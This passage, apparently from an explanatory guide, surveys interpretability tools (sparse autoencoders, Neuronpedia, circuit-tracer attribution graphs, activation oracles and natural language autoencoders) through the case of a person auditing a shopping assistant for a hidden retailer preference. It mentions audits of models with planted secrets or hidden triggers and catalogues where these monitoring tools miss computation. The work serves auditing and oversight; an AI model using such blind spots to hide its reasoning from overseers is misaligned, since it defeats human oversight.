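The best SAEs in the test averaged an F1 of about 0.88, which is the score given by, for example, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled examples, reached 0.974 on the same activations. A probe may therefore serve the home user better than a feature if she already knows which concept she wants to detect and can collect examples of it.

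The SAEs that reconstructed the activations most accurately were poor at finding the known features. They used a design called Matching Pursuit, which picks features one after another and can exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Reconstruction error is the easiest measure for a newcomer to watch during training, but choosing an SAE by it here would have meant choosing the wrong one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately tested SAEs with 4,096 features on data with 16,384, because they expect SAEs for real models to have too few features as well. An SAE that small can't represent every concept separately, which is a fair objection to the test. The test is also easier in one respect, since every concept in it is a single direction by construction, while real models also hold concepts that are not. The benchmark can therefore show that a design fails under favourable conditions,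 but not that the SAE for a particular Gemma model is sound.

### A feature's page on Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. When he published the site's code, the site covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar items, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). By November 2026, it listed more than 40 models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. This total counts a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model its developer made from it as two models.

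Much of the growth came from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It contains SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models in five sizes, each with a base and a chat version. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count more than 64 million features across these ten models. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 256,000 features at three places in every layer, and SAEs with up to a million features at four layers per model. They also adapted every SAE to the chat version, using real users' prompts and Gemma's own answers. The licence lets anyone download and reuse the SAEs.

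Suppose the company built the shopping assistant from one of the Gemma 3 chat models. The fifteenth layer, where the home user made her patch, then has a published SAE, and feature 20,417 has a page on Neuronpedia. The page shows an automatic label, "reliable shipping", and the texts on which the feature was most active, with the tokens that activated it highlighted. It also shows which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely, and how often the feature is active in a large body of text. The frequency helps check the label, since a feature that was active on a third of all tokens could hardly be about shipping.

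She can type her own sentence into the page, and the site will run the model and show how strongly the feature responds to each token. This is the most useful part for an auditor, because she can try texts that aren't on the list. She can also steer the model in the browser. With the feature turned up, she might ask the model which of two identical offers to choose and see whether its answer changes. Neuronpedia also offers all its functions through an API, so she can write a script that repeats a test for each of her hundred prompts. For some models, the site also draws attribution graphs.

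### Searching for Marlow

She will probably not find a feature for Marlow. An SAE can learn only a limited number of features, and a small retailer's name does not help reconstruct enough activations to become one of them. The model more likely represents Marlow through several general features, so she has to look for those.

Neuronpedia has two kinds of search. If she types "trustworthy online shop", the site compares the meaning of her words with the labels and might return features labelled "customer reviews", "online marketplaces" and "brand names in advertisements". She can find a feature this way only if its label is good. (The front page offers a search over 50 million features, fewer than Gemma Scope 2 alone contains, so the figure is either old or covers only part of the collection.)

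She can also paste in a whole prompt and get the features most active on it. This search does not depend on labels. If she runs the prompt with Marlow and again with Varden, her invented shop, she can drop every feature that responds equally to both. That may leave a few dozen features, few enough to read one by one. Reading all 256,000 features in the full SAE would take more than 4,000 hours at one minute each.

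But the website runs Google's Gemma, and the assistant she suspects is a retrained version. She can look up on the site what feature 20,417 responds to in the original model. To see how active it is in the assistant, she has to pass the assistant's activations through the same SAE on her own computer, using SAELens. She first noticed this feature by comparing the two models, which she couldn't have done without this step.

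### When nobody has published an SAE for the model

There is some evidence that reusing the original model's SAE can work. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for chat models by training the base model's SAEs a little further, because earlier DeepMind work had found that most features carry over. Teaching a chat model to compare offers is probably a smaller change than turning a base model into a chat model.

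She can check how well the borrowed SAE fits by running the same prompts through both models and computing

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations)

If the SAE explains 80 per cent of the variance in the original model and 78 per cent in the assistant, the feature list covers nearly as much of the assistant as it did of the original. If the figure drops to 50 per cent, the list leaves out a great deal. Even at 78 per cent, a direction that the company's training added for Marlow might have no feature of its own and end up in the unexplained 22 per cent, because the SAE was not trained on the assistant's activations.

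If nobody had released an SAE for the assistant's model family, she would have to train one herself. She would need a rented GPU, at least two billion tokens, and someone to tell her whether the result is any good. She would then have to collect activating texts and generate labels. Lin's open-source release helps with the display, because anyone can load their own model and SAE into a private copy of Neuronpedia and use its pages, search and steering. For a first audit, she would do better to skip features and use prompts, patching and directions made from averages.

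The supply of published SAEs also depends on a few people. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that its Google DeepMind team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Others still train them, and Neuronpedia now lists Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. An outsider who wants to audit a new model may still have to wait. A month after Gemma Scope 2 came out, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading labels for some of its models.

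### How software writes and grades the labels

Nobody could write 64 million labels by hand, so researchers usually give a language model texts that activate a feature and ask it what they have in common. Another language model often grades the answer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) calls this a self-referential loop, because one model judges another's work and people rarely look at either the label or the grade.

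To grade feature labels in their own study, they collected 20 texts that activated each feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that weak activations counted too. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and they gave each label three scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would score.

- Detection: a grader gets the label and a mixture of texts, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.
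- Fuzzing: a grader gets texts with marked tokens, and has to tell whether the marks are on the activating tokens or on random ones.
- Embedding: a program measures whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to the others, without asking a language model.

The texts that do not activate the feature come from a random sample, which makes the test easier than it sounds. Suppose feature 20,417 responds to every mention of delivery, including late parcels. Few random texts mention delivery, so a grader with the label "reliable shipping" could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The label would get a high score even though the word "reliable" is wrong.

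People without lab training can write labels like these. Neuronpedia began partly as a game in which players described neurons, and Lin reports that half of the more than 10,000 submissions scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model also scored these descriptions.

### Features that stay silent when they should respond

Activating texts show when a feature is active, but not which similar texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses without using labels. For each feature, they took 15 activating texts and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activated it.

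The researchers drew 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. After they removed rare features and those that stopped responding when the texts were shortened, 2,061 remained. Most did well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were the problem, people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate their feature with the originals, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating texts, against 83 per cent of the real ones.

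Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though the share in their own data is about 6 per cent. That is reassuring for someone who picks a single well-scored feature, but less so for a home user, because the study's filter removed 79 per cent of the sample and kept the common and simple features. Features that matter for one kind of shopping advice may well be among those removed. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. An auditor who chooses the largest SAE in the hope of finding something specific has to accept that its features will more often miss relevant text without warning.

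In early trials, Tian and colleagues included the automatic descriptions of features when they asked for new texts, and those texts activated the features less often. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

### Labels that look right one at a time

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to bring human judgement back into diagnosing SAE features. Three interpretability researchers, with one to three years of experience, each spent about two hours using it to diagnose an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each gave a final diagnosis to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

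| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels describe the feature well | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| The labels miss a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| The labels miss the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

In all three sessions, roughly half of the features were in the top row, and most of the failures came from the SAE, because no label can accurately describe a feature that responds to a jumble of unrelated inputs.

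These totals are rough because the classifier produced nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had judged more slowly with help from a language model. The experts' decisions had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five diagnoses, with rare and common ones weighted equally, while the classifiers' had 0.23 to 0.29. An automatic rule based on the scores recognised 10 per cent of the incoherent features and classed 58 per cent of them as well explained. The rule was lenient, accepting an average score of 0.35 when guessing earns 0.5. The reference set is one person's opinion, but experts who read a feature matched it far better than classifiers that extrapolated from a hundred others.

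The rarest failure, and the hardest to notice, is a feature that is inactive on a word it would be expected to cover. Feature 13143 is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates feature 13256 instead. Each feature has an accurate label and would pass inspection on its own. One expert noticed the gap, which has no conceptual reason, only by reading the two side by side. Tian and colleagues describe a related case with a known cause, in which a feature for mathematics is inactive on algebra because a more specific feature is active instead.

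Such a split could badly mislead the home user. For example, one feature might respond to every online retailer except Marlow, and another to Marlow and a few similar names. If she removes the feature labelled "online retailers" and sees no change, she may conclude that the assistant's idea of retailers plays no part in its choice, even though the feature she removed does not cover Marlow, the retailer she is auditing.

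### What the developers have done about it

Neuronpedia's developers have worked mainly on the labels. They announced a new labelling method on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, in June 2025, and later followed it with another for a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the existing methods had produced labels like "snippets of code" for this model, which are true of everything it reads. Instructions written for Python produced labels like "for loop and its iterable". Instructions written for shopping might similarly help an auditor of shopping assistants, but someone who knows the field well would have to write them.

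By Kim and colleagues' figures, most of the failures are features that have no pattern. Better SAEs might repair these, though better instructions can't. The best detectors in SynthSAEBench were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general concepts first and specific ones later. McDougall and colleagues used this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2. But Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also lose sensitivity as they grow.

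For arbitrary splits, a small free tool by Melissa Wessel shows two Neuronpedia features side by side, but the user must already suspect that the pair is a split. SAELens could help find candidates, since split features often have nearly the same direction and a few lines of code can list any feature's closest neighbours.

It also matters whether people read the labels or the texts first. One of Kim and colleagues' experts looked at the labels first and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who read the texts first did not have this problem. Neuronpedia users usually see the label first because the search returns labels. Another expert wanted to be able to type in a text and see whether the feature responds, which Neuronpedia allows.

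For feature 20,417, the home user can run such a test in an evening. She rereads the activating texts with the label covered, writes ten new texts about dependable delivery and ten complaints about late parcels, and runs them all through the SAE on her own assistant. If the feature is active on nine of the texts about dependable delivery and none of the complaints, "reliable shipping" is a fair description. If it is also active on eight of the complaints, it concerns delivery in general, and she no longer has support for her claim that the assistant regards Marlow as the more reliable shipper, although Marlow would still lose the same 20 wins if she removed the feature.

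## How does circuit-tracer build an attribution graph, and what does reading one require?

The home user can now find out which features are active when the assistant reads about Marlow and what they respond to, but not what activates them or how they lead to a recommendation. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to compute such graphs and applied the method to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that computes these graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

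### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. It cannot show how one feature gives rise to another, because the MLPs lie in between and their neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. It reads the same input as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Without offsets, the equations are

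f = σ(Ex)

ŷ = Df

Here x is the MLP's input, f is the list of feature strengths and ŷ is the predicted output. An SAE uses its two tables of weights to break an activation down and then reconstruct it. In a transcoder, E determines what each feature responds to and D determines what that feature adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can follow the computation through the feature.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later MLPs. The prediction for the third layer, for example, has three parts:

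ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs because models often carry the same information forward through many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model really does build up the concept step by step, it hides those steps.

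Researchers can replace all of a model's MLPs with transcoders and run the result as a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such replacements for the 18-layer research model on fairly hard cases, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement chose the same token as the original in half of these cases. Still, a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor guide to why the original chose its token.

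Circuit-tracer corrects its transcoder-based copy of the model for each prompt. It runs the original model, measures each transcoder's error at each token, and adds that error back as a fixed error node. It also reuses two sets of values from the original run, the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head reads from each position, and the divisors the model uses to rescale the residual stream. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output exactly. This would happen even with bad transcoders, because the error nodes make up for whatever they miss, so the match alone is no evidence that the graph is right.

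### One edge in numbers

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's contribution to a later feature is proportional to its activation. The arrow between them, called an edge, has the strength

edge = activation of the source × linear weight from source to target

For example, in the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the source could be a "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" and the target a "say Austin" feature at the last token. The values below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, the residual stream has only two numbers and needs no rescaling.

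For each unit of activation, the "Texas" feature adds (1, 0.5) to the stream at "Dallas". An attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" half of its attention and copies what it finds there, so (0.5, 0.25) arrives. The "say Austin" feature responds to the direction (0.4, 0.2). The weight is therefore

w = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 8, the edge is 8 × 0.25 = 2.0. In a real model, the software adds up such products over every route through the attention heads and the residual stream. The attention has to be fixed. If a stronger "Texas" feature also changed the head's attention to "Dallas", doubling the activation would no longer double the effect.

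The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

| Source | Calculation | Edge to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 8 × 0.25 | 2.0 |
| "capital" feature | 6 × 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The token "Dallas" itself | | 0.8 |
| Error nodes | | 0.6 |
| Feature for other states | 2 × (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| Total | | 4.2 |

The "say Austin" feature is active if 4.2 is above its threshold. The edge from the token itself bypasses "Texas", and the 0.6 from the error nodes can't be interpreted.

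### Pruning the graph

About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. The software prunes it by estimating how much each node influences the output. It ignores minus signs and converts the inputs of each node into shares. In the example, the inputs add up to 5.0 without their signs, so "Texas" supplies 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.4 of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" in turn supplies half of the input to the logit of "Austin", the influence along this path is

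0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The software adds up the influence over all paths from a node to the output and ranks the nodes. By default, it keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80 per cent of the total. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the choice makes a large difference. For a prompt about an acronym, they list these results:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
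|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 80 per cent | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 per cent | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A beginner will prefer the 27-node graph because it fits on a screen, but it accounts for much less of the computation than the 236-node graph.

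### From Dallas to Austin

In a companion paper, Anthropic's researchers analyzed how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B (*circuit-tracer*, 2025). Building the graph takes two commands, one to load the model with its transcoders and one to compute the graph. On Neuronpedia, the user can do this without code by typing a prompt and clicking a button, and the graph appears a few seconds later (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025).

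The reader then has to make sense of it. She can start at the output "Austin" and click back through the nodes that contributed most. For each feature, she can look up its label and activating texts. She pins the nodes that seem to matter and combines those with the same role into groups, which the researchers call supernodes. In the annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, there are 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them in five groups:

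| Name of the group | Nodes | Token where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

A person chose every name and boundary in this table. For example, feature 15,589 in layer 20 is active at both "Dallas" and "is", but only its node at "Dallas" is in the "Texas" group. Lin reports that an older labelling method described feature 5,943 in layer 21, which belongs to the last group, as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while a newer one called it "cities". Even this better label is less useful than the researchers' "say a capital city", because Dallas is also a city and the question is why the model answers with a capital.

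Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The right grouping depends on the prompt. When the model had to write the acronym of a title containing "Digital", they grouped three features that respond to the word in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. On a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between those features might be important. The reader therefore needs some idea of the explanation before grouping the features that support it.

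Here the groups suggest that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, Hanna and colleagues traced a second prompt that replaced Dallas with Oakland, and found features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" as the next token fell from 0.441, the highest of any token, to 0.087. "Sacramento" became the most likely token at 0.303, followed by "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities, at 0.112. The chart of these results words the prompt slightly differently. The software carried out the intervention, but the researchers had to choose the second prompt, the features, the strengths and the range of layers.

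Neuronpedia's steering function also works on the groups in a graph. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" group, and the model output "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, the model output "Albany", the capital of New York. These wrong answers are good evidence because each is missing only the step he interrupted, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to turn one state's capital into another's. Lin considers the results strong evidence but not proof.

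The explanation is also incomplete. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. It reports that Gemma's graph for a reworded version of the prompt also contains shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin. A careful reader would therefore conclude that Gemma 2 2B represents Texas while answering and that this affects which capital it names, but that the model also associates the two cities more directly.

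### How much an intervention proves

An intervention can seem like stronger evidence than it is. The graph's edges already record how strongly one feature acts directly on the next, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment that keeps attention fixed is almost bound to confirm those direct effects. The effects on later steps are the real test. If a reader suppresses "Texas", "say Austin" is almost certain to drop, but the model's final answer may not change.

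The strength of the intervention also matters. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a group called "say _A" barely changed the output, and the researchers saw an effect only when they multiplied it by −5. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they usually report the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They suspect they need such large values because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. But a beginner who keeps increasing the strength until the answer changes can appear to confirm a weak explanation as well as a good one. A fairer test would choose the strength and layers using a few prompts, then check the explanation on others.

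In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence that the graphs assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same change to the original model and the corrected copy. The effects were still similar one layer later but differed more over further layers, so short chains of features are more trustworthy than long ones.

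### Models, memory and versions

Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on such circuits had stopped at 2 billion. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Google's free online notebooks can meet the smaller requirement. The transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library saves memory by leaving much of them on disk until it needs them.

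The paper's two case studies, the Dallas question and a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, reproduce findings that Anthropic had published for its own models. In the Spanish case, suppressing a group of features for Spanish made Gemma continue the sentence in English. These results show that the software works and that the mechanisms are not unique to Claude. But Hanna and colleagues knew in advance what to look for, and they did not test whether a newcomer could correctly explain an unknown behaviour.

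Circuit-tracer supported only per-layer transcoders until version 0.2, released in August 2025, added cross-layer ones. The library normally uses TransformerLens to run the model, but it can also use nnsight, which gives it access to most language models on Hugging Face. The package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 describes the nnsight option as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The page also lists transcoders for the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The package comes from a personal copy of the code, not from the repository given in the paper, so users should check the developers' repository before installing it.

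Circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every MLP in a model, so access to more architectures helps only if transcoders are available for them. Even for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a set of cross-layer transcoders would take about 210 hours on one H100.

The home user's assistant is a retrained Gemma 3 chat model, so she can use the transcoders published for the original model with the nnsight option. One of the library's demonstrations similarly applies transcoders from the base Gemma 2 model to its chat version. Where the transcoders don't fit the assistant, the error nodes will grow. She can check this with the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that leads back to tokens in the prompt instead of to error nodes. If the score is 0.6 for the original Gemma and 0.4 for the assistant on the same prompt, much of what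 the company's training changed may be in the part she can't read. She can also compute a graph for her own assistant, upload it to Neuronpedia and read it in the website's interface.

### When attention makes the choice

These graphs are poorly suited to her question about Marlow. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to the letter itself and to a feature that responds to tokens after "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model's attention heads selected the option, and the method takes attention patterns as given.

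If the home user traces the prompt from her activation patch, which also offers options A and B, she will probably see that the assistant said "A" because the prompt contained an "A". Asking for the shop's name instead would not help much. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that name because it came after "Aunt". A graph for the assistant's answer "Marlow" would likewise lead back to the name in the prompt but not show why the assistant attended to it rather than to Pell's.

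She can get around part of the problem with a prompt that doesn't contain its answer, such as "Parcels from Marlow usually arrive". The next token might be "early" or "late", and circuit-tracer can trace the difference between two logits as well as a single logit. If the graph leads from Marlow's name through features for dependable shops to "early", she has evidence that the assistant associates Marlow with good delivery. To show that it uses this association when it chooses between offers, she still has to go back to her original prompts and remove the features. She will also have to identify the features again, because feature 20,417 came from an SAE and the transcoders have different features, numbered separately.

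Anthropic later extended the method to attention. Lindsey and colleagues noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet reproduced the extension on open-weight models. OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, has since made graphs that include attention, and Neuronpedia's developers announced circuit tracing with attention in 2026. For a question like the home user's, including attention may matter more than using larger transcoders.

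### What else a graph can miss

Error nodes sometimes make up much of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. They found features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace what had caused the refusal. The transcoders had presumably been trained on little text like this. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger may need to use similarly strange prompts.

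Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may act as it does because a feature is switched off. In Anthropic's companion paper, features for well-known people suppressed other features that normally make Claude say it can't answer. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan would not contain the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The home user can make the same kind of comparison between Marlow and Varden, the shop she invented. If the assistant has a feature for distrusting unfamiliar shops, it might be active for Varden and missing from Marlow's graph. From Marlow's graph alone, she could conclude that the assistant favors Marlow in particular when it just prefers familiar shops.

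Each graph covers one next token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of a program's steps on a single input. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A feature that seems general may also apply to only some cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but each one they found was active on only some. The home user would have the same trouble combining the graphs of her hundred ties, since different features could play the same role in different graphs.

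Many prompts may not yield a useful graph. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2025 work, only about 25 per cent of prompts gave the researchers satisfying insight. This is only a rough guide for an outsider, because the figure is second-hand and concerns specialists studying their own company's model. At that rate, she would understand about 25 of her hundred graphs. She could not assume that the model works the same way on the other 75 prompts, because the prompts that are easy to trace may differ from the rest.

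### What other laboratories found

Several groups have reproduced the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library, and Goodfire built a version for internal use. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, though they had gaps and parts that could not be interpreted. They also write that many graphs have too many error nodes for the important parts to be traced. Some of the method's inventors helped write the review, so its praise is somewhat less independent, though their involvement makes the admission about error nodes more credible.

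The laboratories trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and found, as Ameisen and colleagues had, that cross-layer transcoders generally perform best. They judged per-layer transcoders worse but not dramatically so, which is good news for people with little computing power. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that training went significantly worse unless they shuffled the data token by token, which requires a lot of storage. The laboratories, however, found that skipping the shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoders.

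No single measure identified the best transcoders. In one experiment, the researchers trained a set further so that a model using them would behave more like the original. The gap in behaviour shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 by their measure, but the transcoders became no better for building graphs, as the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The disagreements about what the graphs mean are harder for an auditor to settle. Goodfire's researchers studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. They found interpretable features that contribute to the right answer, many of them active only for a narrow range of years. One feature responded to odd numbers by promoting even ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study of the same behaviour used other methods and described the computation somewhat differently. The Goodfire researchers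 think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation.

Addition raises the same doubt. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues did not recover the helix from attribution graphs and suspect that transcoders can "shatter" it into many separate features. The graph as a whole may therefore misrepresent how the model adds, even if each feature in it affects the answer.

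Addition should also be the easiest place to read features, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot exactly when each feature is active. Before making these plots, Ameisen and colleagues tried to label the features from ordinary example texts and made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. The home user can't run every possible shopping question, so she has to judge the features in her graph from the kind of example texts that misled the researchers.

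## Can tools that translate activations into words replace expert reading?

To use features, a home user has to work out what each one stands for from example texts. Newer methods translate activations into words directly. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. All three are free to download for some open-weight models.

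### Asking another model

An activation oracle is a language model with extra training that lets it take activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to study. The user writes a question with a placeholder for each activation, such as "Layer 15: ? ? Which shop does the assistant prefer?" Near the start of the oracle's computation, the software adds the activations at the placeholders:

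new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation being studied. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. If v is (30, 40), which has length 50, and h has length 10, the software adds (6, 8).

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions given to the studied model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, and researchers can make as many of these examples as they like from ordinary text. Training took 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

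To check that oracles do more than repeat the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for copies without oracle training. The training helped, but someone with a single question would still usually get a wrong answer. In audits of models with planted secrets, the oracles matched or beat the other white-box methods. They also worked on retrained models, although they had learned only from the original models' activations, so home users may not need to train a new oracle for each retrained model.

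Karvonen and colleagues released oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a demonstration on GitHub. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's menu listed NLAs and the Jacobian lens but not oracles. A home user auditing an assistant built on Gemma 3 would have to train her own oracle.

She would then need to be careful with her questions. The oracles are often wrong, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they usually answer anyway. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If she asked whether the assistant trusts Marlow, an oracle might recover the name from the activation and answer from its own associations with Marlow. To check for this, she could ask the same question about Pell, and ask it again about activations from a prompt unrelated to shopping. If the oracle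 answers yes every time, its answer about Marlow isn't evidence that the assistant trusts Marlow.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA receives no question, so the user cannot suggest the answer by accident. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (V) turns an activation into text. The reconstructor (R) gets only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible:

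loss = ‖a − R(V(a))‖²

If the activation a is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the variance across all activations is 0.4, an average loss of 0.08 gives an explained variance of 1 − 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.8, on the same scale as for SAEs.

The researchers hope that if another model can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must contain much of what the activation encodes. But the loss does not require the text to be readable, or even to describe the activation in any ordinary sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the explained variance to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating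 them into French. The score dropped only a little, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they edited an explanation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

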